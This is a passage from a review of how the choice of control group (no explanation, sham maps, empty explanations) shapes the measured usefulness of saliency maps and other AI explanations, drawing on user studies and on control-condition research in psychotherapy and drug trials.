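- **Finding a bias:** a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, like the one described earlier.
- **Learning an expert strategy:** a classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves, which most people cannot do.
- **Understanding failures:** a classifier often confused two species of fox. The photographs came from ImageNet.

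In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was right about half of the photographs. People who ignored its behaviour and named the correct animal every time would therefore have predicted only half of its answers.

Colin and colleagues report a score called Utility. For one session, it is the accuracy of the group with a map divided by the accuracy of the group without one:

Utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

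A ratio of 1 means that the map made no difference. The overall score is defined as the area under the curve of these ratios, and the published values match a plain average of the three sessions. In the husky task, for example, people scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without a map. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34.

The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three sessions, with Utility in brackets. The plain gradient map shows each pixel's gradient, and SmoothGrad averages these maps over several slightly altered copies of the photograph.

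| What people saw during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Plain gradient map | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |

In the husky task, Grad-CAM clearly helped, whichever control is used. It beat no map by 20.9 points and the sham by 23.9 points. Colin and colleagues found the first difference highly significant (p < 0.001). They do not report a test for the second, but it is larger and the groups were about the same size. The choice of control matters more for the plain gradient map, which helped less. It beat no map by 4.0 points, which was not significant, but beat the sham by 7.0 points.

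In the leaf task, by contrast, people did slightly better with the sham than with no map, so Grad-CAM's lead falls from 7.4 points over no map to 5.9 over the sham. Three other methods, including SmoothGrad and the plain gradient map, significantly outperformed no map in this task, but Grad-CAM did not.

### How a sham can make every map look useful

The last session of the fox task gives the most striking contrast. People with Grad-CAM maps predicted 54.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 58.8% for people without a map and 48.5% for people with the sham. Grad-CAM thus seems to harm people by one standard and help them by the other. The same session gives these results for all six methods:

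| Method, last fox session | Lead over no map (points) | Lead over the sham (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −4.7 | 5.6 |
| Occlusion | −3.7 | 6.6 |
| Plain gradient map | −0.6 | 9.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.5 | 9.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Gradient × Input | 3.8 | 14.1 |

In this session, all six maps appear to help when the sham is the only control. Comparison with the group without a map shows that most of this apparent benefit comes from the sham group's poor performance.

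Neither difference between Grad-CAM and the control groups is reliable. Each group gave only about 210 answers in the session, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 9.5 points even if we treat every answer as independent. A test across all eight groups found no significant differences in the fox task. The sham group's low score is probably partly due to chance, since that group scored 60.7% and 59.2% in the earlier sessions, close to the scores of the group without a map. Over all three sessions, people with Grad-CAM did slightly worse than both control groups.

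Colin and colleagues conclude from the sham's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data only suggest this. The sham group scored 3.0 points lower than the group without a map in the husky task and 3.8 points lower in the fox task, but 1.6 points higher in the leaf task. With about 630 answers per group in each task, the margin of error is at least 5 points, and Colin and colleagues report no test of these differences.

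Harm is plausible, though, because every participant practised using maps to infer a classifier's rules before the main task. People in the sham group had therefore just learned to rely on highlights when they received ones unrelated to the classifier. In the husky task, a highlight on the animal would have drawn their attention away from the background, which the classifier used.

The researchers included the sham to check whether maps help merely by making people more engaged. The husky results count against that explanation, since the sham did not raise accuracy. But the check works only if people engaged with the sham as much as with the real maps. The supplement gives the average time people took with each real map (155 to 274 seconds across methods and tasks), but no times for the sham group or the group without a map.

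The choice of control does not explain why the real maps failed in the fox task. Colin and colleagues first tested whether those maps were less faithful to how the classifier works, or more complex, but neither seemed to be the reason. They also found that the highlighted areas looked more alike between the two categories in the fox task than in most of the other comparisons, which seemed a better explanation. Maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses without showing which features it detects there, so they may be of little use for such similar animals.

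### The same problem with written explanations

A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in a task without images. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages afterwards. During practice, one group got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and a third got none. Everyone then completed ten test cases without explanations.

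People who had seen useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller errors than those who had seen none (p = 0.073). People who had seen empty explanations did slightly worse than those who had seen none. That difference was not significant (p = 0.47), but it was enough to make the benefit of useful explanations significant when the comparison group had seen empty ones.

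The result also depends on how errors are scored. Participants lost a quarter of their bonus for each year of error, so errors beyond four years cost them nothing extra. By this measure, the group with useful explanations did significantly better than both other groups. The useful explanations therefore probably helped, but the empty ones made the evidence for this look stronger than it was.

Participants rated the empty and useful explanations as equally satisfying. A study measuring only satisfaction would have missed the difference in what people learned.

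### Empty explanations and agreement with the AI

When people can see the AI's answer, an uninformative explanation may also make them more willing to accept it. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from a psychology experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave an empty reason, "because I have to make copies".

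Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a mock-up of an app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the mother's details were "necessary for the algorithm". When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without them did. People with either kind of explanation also tended to rate the app as more trustworthy.

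The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the difference between four people and none could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The real explanations also included the app's certainty, which several people gave as their reason for choosing the salad, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation itself. Since there was no correct lunch, the experiment measures persuasion rather than accuracy.

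A larger experiment shows how persuading people to follow an AI can make them more accurate. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), groups of about 80 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right 87% of the time, compared with 51.1% for unaided people. Some participants saw the AI's answer with the words most important to that answer highlighted, while others saw the answer with the same number of randomly chosen words highlighted.

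People agreed with the AI 78.7% of the time when they saw real highlights and 73.4% when they saw random ones. The difference was significant, so the real highlights conveyed something useful. But people who saw random highlights also agreed with the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its answer.

Lai and Tan's comparison of real and random highlights concerns agreement, but it also implies something about accuracy. A person is right after agreeing with a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. If people with random highlights had agreed equally often with right and wrong answers, their accuracy would have been:

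0.87 × 0.734 + 0.13 × 0.266 ≈ 67%

The true figure should be slightly higher, because they agreed more often with right answers. People who saw only the AI's answer were 61.9% accurate, and those with real highlights were 72.5% accurate. About half of this 10.6-point gain could therefore come from the presence of highlights rather than from their information.

Agreeing with the AI more often raises accuracy only when the AI is usually right. A prediction-only control is therefore most likely to overstate the value of a map's information when the AI is very accurate, and a sham map is most useful in that case. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study never saw the classifier's answers to the test photographs, so the sham map could not raise their accuracy by making them agree with the classifier more often.

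Other irrelevant or discouraging details can also increase agreement with the AI. In another part of their experiment, Lai and Tan told people that the AI was right only 50% of the time, and people followed it more often than when they heard nothing about its accuracy. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

Uninformative explanations can make people trust an AI less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw bogus explanations than when they saw none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If an obviously poor sham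 makes people distrust the AI, a real map would seem to improve accuracy simply because it doesn't cause that distrust.

### Does believing in AI help improve performance?

To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have told people that an AI was helping them when there was none. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people solving word puzzles that an AI was reading their stress levels through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) attached electrodes to people's hands and claimed that an AI was using them to adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested an ordinary computer mouse that they described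 as AI-assisted.

In all three experiments, the same people worked with and without the supposed help:

| Study | People analysed | Expected performance, without → with fake AI | Actual performance, without → with fake AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 21.1 → 24.4 of 40 puzzles | 60.8% → 61.2% correct |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 to 64 | 129.8 → 142.5 of 200 letters | 89.4% → 90.1% correct |
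| von Felten and colleagues | 27 to 28 | 3.6 → 5.6 on a 7-point scale | 9.0% → 8.2% errors |

The figures from von Felten and colleagues are for a mouse with "predictive AI". They also tested a version that supposedly used body signals, which raised expectations just as much and left the error rate at 9.0%. The expected scores from Kloft and colleagues are averages of the estimates people gave before and after the task.

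People expected to do much better with the fake AI, but their performance hardly changed. Only Kloft and colleagues found a measurable improvement, with people 0.7 percentage points more accurate and about 7 milliseconds faster. The accuracy gain was about as large as the gain from practice between the two halves of the session. Von Felten and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, because they chose their sample size to detect a medium one.

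The effect on ratings was less consistent. Participants in Kosch and colleagues' study still believed after the task that they had done better with the AI. The people who used the fake AI mouse did not rate it as easier to use or less tiring on standard questionnaires, although in interviews many called it smoother or faster.

Researchers cannot easily remove these expectations by warning people. Kloft and colleagues told half their participants that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but on average even these people expected to do better with it. In a follow-up, 90 people all read the negative description. Those who had to prove they understood it did not expect to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall.

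In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, people who expected more from the AI tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28). This does not show that expectations caused the improvement, since the researchers did not control how much each person expected. Still, two groups with different expectations may differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to their maps.

These experiments suggest that belief alone would add little to the accuracy of people using saliency maps. But the fake AI gave no answers, so it could not have produced the agreement that Lai and Tan observed. The larger risk in a saliency map study is probably that the map makes the AI's answer more persuasive, not that it makes people try harder.

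### Checking what participants expect

A sham holds belief constant only if both groups expect the same amount of help, and researchers can measure these expectations. Kloft and colleagues asked people how many of 200 letters they expected to identify with the AI and how many without it. They also asked whether people expected to be faster and to do better overall. After the task, they repeated the questions in the past tense.

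A saliency map study could adapt these questions. Suppose that people with real maps expect to label 31 of 40 photographs correctly with the highlights and 27 without them, while people with sham maps expect 28 and 27. The first group expects the highlights to add four correct labels, and the second expects them to add one. The sham maps have not made expectations equal, so part of any difference in accuracy between the groups could come from their expectations.

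If both groups read the same instructions, they will probably expect the same help until they see a map. Researchers therefore need to ask about expectations again after a few practice images, when people have had a chance to notice that the sham map makes no sense. Answers from the end of the study are harder to interpret, because people who did well may credit the map for their performance.

Researchers can also ask whether people believed the story. After Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception, 27 of 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 partly, and 10 not at all. None of the 28 people who used the fake AI mouse suspected a deception, even when asked directly. The two results are not quite comparable, because people who have just learned of a deception may overstate how suspicious they had been.

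A statistically insignificant difference in expectations does not show that the groups expected the same help, especially in a small study. Reporting the size of the difference with its margin of error, along with how long each group spent on each image, is more informative. Adjusting the accuracy results for expectations afterwards can also mislead, because a good map may raise expectations by helping, and the adjustment would then remove part of its real benefit.

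A sham map can harm participants' performance even when they expect as much help from it as from a real map, because they may trust it and be misled. Researchers can detect this harm only by including a group that sees the same screen without any map.

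## How do saliency maps fare against other kinds of explanation?

Saliency maps usually do worse than other kinds of explanation in published comparisons, but many of these comparisons come from researchers introducing the alternative. The evidence suggests that which kind works better depends on the task, whether the AI is right, and how well people know the things in the images. Comparing two explanations cannot show that either is useful unless another group sees no explanation.

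### What the alternatives show

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not what the network detected there. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *CRAFT* with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary map highlights part of the photograph without explaining the mistake. Their method, also called CRAFT, suggests that the network had detected "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow.

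| Explanation | What people see | What it adds to a map |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training images | Photographs the network learned from that resemble the new one or strongly influenced the answer | What the category looks like |
| Prototypes | Typical parts of training images, matched to parts of the new image | Which learned pattern each part resembles |
| Named concepts | Scores for features that the user names, such as "floppy ears" | How much a category depends on each feature |
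| Concepts with maps | Groups of image patches that share a pattern, and a map for each pattern | What the network detected in each place |

The best-known method for named concepts is TCAV. The user collects images that contain a feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The software finds how the network's internal activity differs between these images and others, and measures how much a category's score changes when the activity shifts in that direction. TCAV can therefore reveal only features that the user thought to test.

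CRAFT finds its concepts automatically. It cuts images that the network assigns to one category into patches and records the network's activity for each patch in a table, A. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that approximately reproduce A:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

W contains a small number of recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts, and U records how much of each pattern each patch contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so every patch is a sum of patterns. To show what a concept means, CRAFT displays the patches that contain the most of it. It estimates the concept's importance by varying the amounts in U and measuring how much the network's output changes. It then uses Grad-CAM to map each concept separately.

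### Maps against concepts

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three tasks from Colin and colleagues' study, in which people learn to predict a classifier's answers. They also tested CRAFT's concepts without the maps, and ACE, an older method that finds concepts automatically. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions of each task:

| What people saw during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
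|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best of six saliency maps | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

In the husky task, CRAFT's 12.0-point lead over the best map is too large to be due to chance. But the concepts alone led by only 2.3 points, and adding maps to them gained another 9.7. The maps therefore seem to have contributed a lot to CRAFT's lead once people could also see what each map referred to.

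The other two tasks provide no good evidence that CRAFT is better. Its 1.1-point lead on the leaf task is well within chance variation, and on the fox task it did worse than all six maps and 7.8 points worse than no explanation. The fox task is an exception to Müller's claim that combining maps with concepts was more helpful than standard maps in all the studies that tried it.

Fel and colleagues also seem to have compared new participants with people from the earlier study, which the table does not show. They describe new participants only for the three concept groups, and the scores they report for the maps and for no explanation are identical to those in the earlier study. If they did reuse the earlier results, random assignment did not make the groups comparable. Using the same design and screening steps reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents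 the same comparison again, not a second experiment.

### Looking for a hidden flaw

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared existing methods rather than introducing a new one, although one of the four researchers, Been Kim, had helped create TCAV. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training photographs of one breed.

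Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores, the most influential training images, or only the classifier's predictions. The researchers warned one group of participants about possible irrelevant signals and did not warn the other. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
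|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated flawed classifiers lower than people who saw only predictions did. Their rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so they were less enthusiastic but did not reject the classifiers. People who saw influential training images also gave sound classifiers a 3, so they may have been more sceptical in general and not have noticed the flaw.

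Only people who had both concept scores and a warning gave flawed classifiers a median rating below 3. Concept scores therefore did better than saliency maps, but the situation suited them, because TCAV can test a suspected feature directly. It would not help a user who did not know what to look for.

Even a user who knows what to look for may misread a saliency map. In tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often highlighted an added signal even when the classifier did not rely on it. A highlighted hospital tag could therefore lead someone to reject a sound classifier.

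*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a different way of evaluating explanations and concludes that some may reveal unknown flaws after all. However, the method measures the information that explanations contain, which people may not be able to use.

### When maps help and when examples help

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps and example images in the same experiment. They randomly assigned participants to 15 conditions and analysed the answers of 631 people. For each of 150 photographs, participants predicted which of two categories an AI had chosen. Some saw saliency maps, some saw two example images from each category, some saw both, and 76 saw neither.

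The AI was wrong about 100 of the 150 photographs. People without explanations mostly assumed that it would give the answer they would give themselves, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. They therefore predicted its correct answers well and its errors badly. Maps and carefully chosen examples together improved their predictions of errors but made their predictions of correct answers worse:

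| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, in the experiment | Overall, if the AI were right 90% of the time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% | 80.0% |
| Examples and maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

The explanations raised accuracy by 5.2 points in the experiment but would lower it by 4.6 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time. At these rates, they would help overall only if the AI was right less than about 64% of the time.

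Maps and examples had different effects. Maps raised the odds of a correct prediction by about half when the AI was wrong, and lowered them by just over 40% when it was right. Yang and colleagues suggest that maps reveal when the AI is relying on something odd. Maps do this best with familiar things. Most people can see that a flagpole is the wrong place to look when identifying a barn, but few know which part of a terrier distinguishes it from a similar breed.

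Examples helped most when the AI was right about something unfamiliar, probably because they showed people what the categories look like. Nguyen and colleagues' findings on dog breeds fit this explanation, since nearest examples led to better results than Grad-CAM once most of the AI's labels were right.

The measured benefit of the examples also depends on the control. When the AI was right, carefully chosen examples more than doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with "random" ones. But the random examples were a weak control, because Yang and colleagues used a computer model of the learner to spread them evenly from very helpful to very misleading. About half of them should therefore have pointed to the wrong answer. When the researchers combined the chosen and random examples and compared them with no examples, they found no significant effect.

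Yang and colleagues had little reason to favour either explanation because they derived both from their own theory of teaching. Some people saw neither maps nor examples, so the experiment shows what each one adds, although it did not test them directly against each other.

### Maps against written explanations

Models that process both images and text can explain their answers in words, a newer alternative to saliency maps. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compares written and visual explanations for clinical decisions. The 2026 puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between maps and written explanations, but its groups were small.

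Written explanations can also work where maps cannot. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants judged an AI's answers about images they could not see, as a blind user might have to. The experiment tested whether scores for the quality of the AI's explanations helped them. A saliency map would be useless in that situation, so this kind of experiment cannot show which explanation is better for people who can see the image.

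### Do researchers choose comparators that will lose?

Plain maps did worse in 76% of the comparisons in Müller's review. Drug research gives a reason to be wary of this figure. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two doctors read 30 abstracts from sponsored trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged that 27 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

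Heres and colleagues found several ways the design of a trial might have helped its sponsor. Some trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although doses above 8 mg caused more side effects without working better. Others limited olanzapine to 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove these choices affected the results.

A later review, *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, found a similar pattern, with differences in industry-funded trials favouring the funder's drug in five of six cases. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and found that some drugs, including olanzapine, were more effective than others. Similarly, saliency maps could still be worse than many alternatives even if the published comparisons exaggerate the difference.

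Bias may be harder to spot in research on explanations than in antipsychotic trials. Each antipsychotic had a company that wanted to show it was better, so biased trials contradicted one another. Plain saliency maps are the standard that new methods try to improve on, and few researchers have a stake in defending them. If most comparisons favour the new method, the results will agree with one another and look more reliable than they are.

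An explanation's inventors can unintentionally give it an advantage. They know how to adjust their own method but may use an older method with its default settings. They may also choose a task that requires the information their method provides. In one experiment that Müller describes, people predicted which areas of an image affected the AI's answer. They did better with a tree of maps than with a standard map. The tree showed how different areas changed the AI's confidence, which was almost exactly the information the task required, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

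Researchers still test their own improvements to saliency maps against other saliency maps. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps from standard methods, either with or without the paper's correction. Everyone saw maps, so the comparison can show whether the correction helps, but not whether seeing a map is better than seeing none.

### What makes a comparison fair?

People shown saliency maps and people shown concept scores need equal training. A coloured map may seem easier to understand than a concept score, so the concept-score group could do badly because nobody taught them to read the scores. Researchers can give both groups the same number of practice images and the same feedback, then check that each group understands its explanations.

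The groups also need equal time, because several concepts with example patches take longer to study than one map. If people shown concepts do better, the extra time looking at the image may be the reason. Researchers can set the same time limit for everyone, or let people work at their own pace and report both speed and accuracy. Fel and colleagues say only that their experiment took about five to eight minutes, so it is unclear whether some groups studied longer than others.

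Researchers should put as much effort into tuning the saliency map as into tuning the alternative explanation. They can use a pilot study with separate images to choose the type of map, its level of detail and its colours. These choices can matter. Müller describes an experiment on bone fractures in which more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, and the colours made a difference for less experienced ones.

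Researchers should choose the task, the images and the measure of success before they know the results. Otherwise, they could try several tasks and publish only the one in which their method wins. It helps to use tasks from an earlier study and to report all of them. Fel and colleagues did both, so readers can see that CRAFT failed on the fox task. But several of them had worked on the earlier study and already knew how saliency maps had performed in each task.

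### Why a tie needs a third group

Comparing saliency maps only with another kind of explanation doesn't show whether either one helps. Suppose people get 75% of answers right with a map and 75% with similar training images. If people with neither explanation get 65%, both explanations help. If they get 75%, neither helps, and if they get 80%, both do harm. Without a group that gets no explanation, researchers also cannot tell whether the experiment could have detected a useful explanation, a property that trial researchers call assay sensitivity.

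In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, people who had no warning gave flawed classifiers the same rating, 3, with all three explanations. People who saw only the predictions gave a rating of 4, and without that comparison the ratings would not show that the explanations made any difference.

Drug trials have the same problem. *Pharmacotherapy for Borderline Personality Disorder* describes a trial that compared olanzapine with asenapine and found few differences. Neither drug had been shown to work for this disorder, and the trial had no placebo group. According to the review, even if asenapine had clearly done better, it would have been uncertain whether patients benefited at all.

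Researchers must also decide beforehand how large a difference can be and still count as a tie. Heres and colleagues criticise trials that treated a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of its rival's effect. By that standard, a map that raised accuracy by 7 points would tie with examples that raised it by 10.

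## How far do the rules of clinical and psychological trials carry over?

The clinical and psychological rule that a control should fit the research question works just as well for studies of saliency maps. The warnings about unequal expectations and about trials too insensitive to detect a benefit also apply. Other rules fit less well, because withholding a map from a volunteer who is sorting photographs of dogs does no harm, difficulty identifying birds does not clear up naturally as some illnesses do, and there is no agreed "usual care" for people who work with an AI.

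### How much the control matters in trials

In a trial of a psychological treatment, the effect is the treated group's improvement minus the control group's. The measured benefit of a saliency map is the same kind of difference. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) conclude in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials* that the result can depend as much on the control as on the treatment.

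Mohr, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Control condition design and implementation features in controlled trials*, examined this in psychotherapy for depression, using 188 comparisons from 125 trials. The effects differed significantly between types of control. A passage from the paper that ME/CFS Skeptic (2021) quotes on an online forum gives these standardised effects:

| Control | Effect of psychotherapy |
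|---|---|
| Waiting list or usual care | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| No treatment, one component of the therapy, or placebo | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Active comparator, pill placebo or minimal treatment | Small and not significant |

According to the same passage, this range is far wider than the differences between psychotherapies. However, ME/CFS Skeptic points out that the analysis pooled different therapies, so part of the range could arise if researchers tended to test weaker therapies against particular controls.

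Therapy also had a smaller lead when the therapists in the control group followed a manual, had training and supervision, or worked in trials where researchers checked that they delivered the sessions as planned. The equivalent in a saliency map study is to give the control group equally careful instructions and practice. For example, a confidence-only group is a weaker control if its members never learn what a score of 0.6 means.

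A larger and more recent analysis, *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024), separates waiting lists from usual care. It pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. The effect size of therapy was 0.95 against waiting lists and 0.63 against usual care. The two sets of trials differed in other ways, such as where they recruited patients, but the gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for these differences.

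Cuijpers and colleagues also checked whether the gap came from the therapy groups or the control groups. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 during the trials and patients in usual care by 0.64, but the researchers found few signs that patients given therapy improved more in one set of trials than in the other. The 0.27 difference between the control groups is close to the 0.32 difference in the measured effect of therapy. Much as in the age-guessing experiment, the measured benefit changed mostly because the control condition did.

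Publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to be published more often, also inflated the overall effect. Adjusting for it cut the effect from 0.77 to 0.43, a drop about as large as the gap between the two controls.

The most dramatic contrast comes from Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of physical activities on positive emotions in children and adolescents*, who pooled 15 randomised trials with participants aged 7 to 25:

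| Control | Studies | Standardised effect of physical activity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 5 | 2.18 | 0.90 to 3.47 |
| Usual care | 8 | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.34 |
| Active placebo | 2 | 0.34 | −0.50 to 1.19 |

An effect of 2.18 is implausibly large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average young person who exercised would score higher than about 98% of those who did not. The results within each row also varied far more than chance would explain. Two studies are too few to draw useful conclusions about active placebos.

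Trials with different controls also differed in other ways. Three of the five studies with untreated controls tested aerobic exercise, compared with two of the eight with usual care. Aerobic exercise had an average effect of 1.88, while yoga, tai chi and similar practices had almost none. Three of the five studies with untreated controls also measured self-esteem, the outcome with the largest effect. Zhao and colleagues' figures therefore show how much published effects can differ between controls, but not how much of the difference the controls caused. Müller's review of saliency map studies has the same weakness.

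Sometimes the choice of control makes no visible difference. *Magnitude of response in treatment and control groups within psychedelic trials*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the advantage of psychedelic treatment over control did not appear to depend on the type of control.

When the controls do matter, they can distort comparisons between treatments. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* found that every drug trial it reviewed used a placebo pill, while the psychotherapy trials had 14 waiting lists, 28 usual-care groups and 20 other controls. A larger published effect for therapy than for drugs could therefore reflect only controls that were easier to beat. A reader could make the same mistake with explanations by comparing one method's lead over unaided people with another method's lead over people who already have the AI's confidence score.

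### Why a waiting list can be worse than nothing

Using a waiting list as the control may leave patients worse off than giving them no treatment. Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, combined 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. A nocebo is something inactive that makes people worse, usually because they expect it to. The odds of a patient responding, meaning getting substantially better, were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list (95% interval 1.3 to 5.7). For example, if 20% of patients on a waiting list responded, about 42% of untreated patients would.

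That estimate is fragile because the difference was no longer significant when Furukawa and colleagues tried to adjust for publication bias, and there were too few high-quality trials to repeat the analysis with those alone. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, which covers 123 trials and 12,596 participants, found a smaller odds ratio of 1.93 (1.30 to 2.86). With that ratio, 33% of untreated patients would respond in the same example. Waiting lists were again the weakest control, followed by no treatment, psychological placebos and placebo pills.

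There are several possible reasons. *The Other Side of the Coin*, a paper on nocebo effects in psychotherapy, describes the suggestion that patients expect to get no better without treatment and give up their own ways of coping while they wait. Mohr and colleagues add that researchers may ask people on a waiting list not to seek help elsewhere. *Internet psychotherapeutic interventions for anxiety disorders* suggests that patients may exaggerate their symptoms at the end of the wait to justify the treatment they were promised.

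Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023) dispute that waiting does harm. In *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, they examined the control groups in 107 trials of digital treatments for depression. People on waiting lists improved by 0.29 in the short term, which Tong and colleagues take as a refutation of the nocebo theory. But depression often lifts without treatment, so people on a waiting list can improve and still do so less than they would have otherwise. Only a comparison with untreated people who aren't on a waiting list can settle the question.

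In some saliency map studies, participants expect to get help later, as patients on a waiting list do. After the first scan, the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' experiment knew that help would follow each unaided judgement, so they may have put less effort into that judgement. If so, their unaided score would be too low, and the apparent benefit of the AI and the map too high. An unaided group that never gets help would not have this reason to make less effort.

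### Expecting the same improvement

Many researchers try to equalise expectations with an active control, a different activity that takes as much time and effort as the treatment. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), Boot, Simons and colleagues argue that this works only if both groups expect the same improvement on the same tests.

Boot and colleagues' main example is research on video games. Several experiments had found that practice with a fast action game improved vision and attention more than practice with a slower game, such as Tetris. Boot and colleagues showed people clips of the games and asked how much playing each would help with various tests. People expected the action game to help more with the vision and attention tests on which its players had improved more. The control groups in the earlier experiments had been just as busy but probably hadn't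 expected the same benefits, so expectations could explain the results, although this doesn't prove that they did.

Expectations of real and sham maps can therefore match for one outcome but not for another. People might expect both maps to help equally with finding a tumour, but only the real one to help them judge whether the AI is reliable. A general question about whether the map will be useful would miss this difference, so researchers need to ask about expectations for each outcome they measure.

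The control may also be less engaging than the treatment. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with education about depression, which was meant to provide the same general support. The education sessions were 30 minutes shorter, and 73% of that group completed at least 12 of the 16 sessions, compared with 87% of the therapy group. Freedland and colleagues note that the education was a different treatment, not the therapy without the ingredients specific to it.

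Few people leave a short online experiment halfway through, but researchers often exclude participants who fail attention checks. Colin and colleagues excluded more than a third of their recruits. If people who see senseless maps lose interest and fail the checks more often, those who remain in the sham group will be unusually diligent. Their scores will then be too high, which will make the real map's benefit look smaller than it is.

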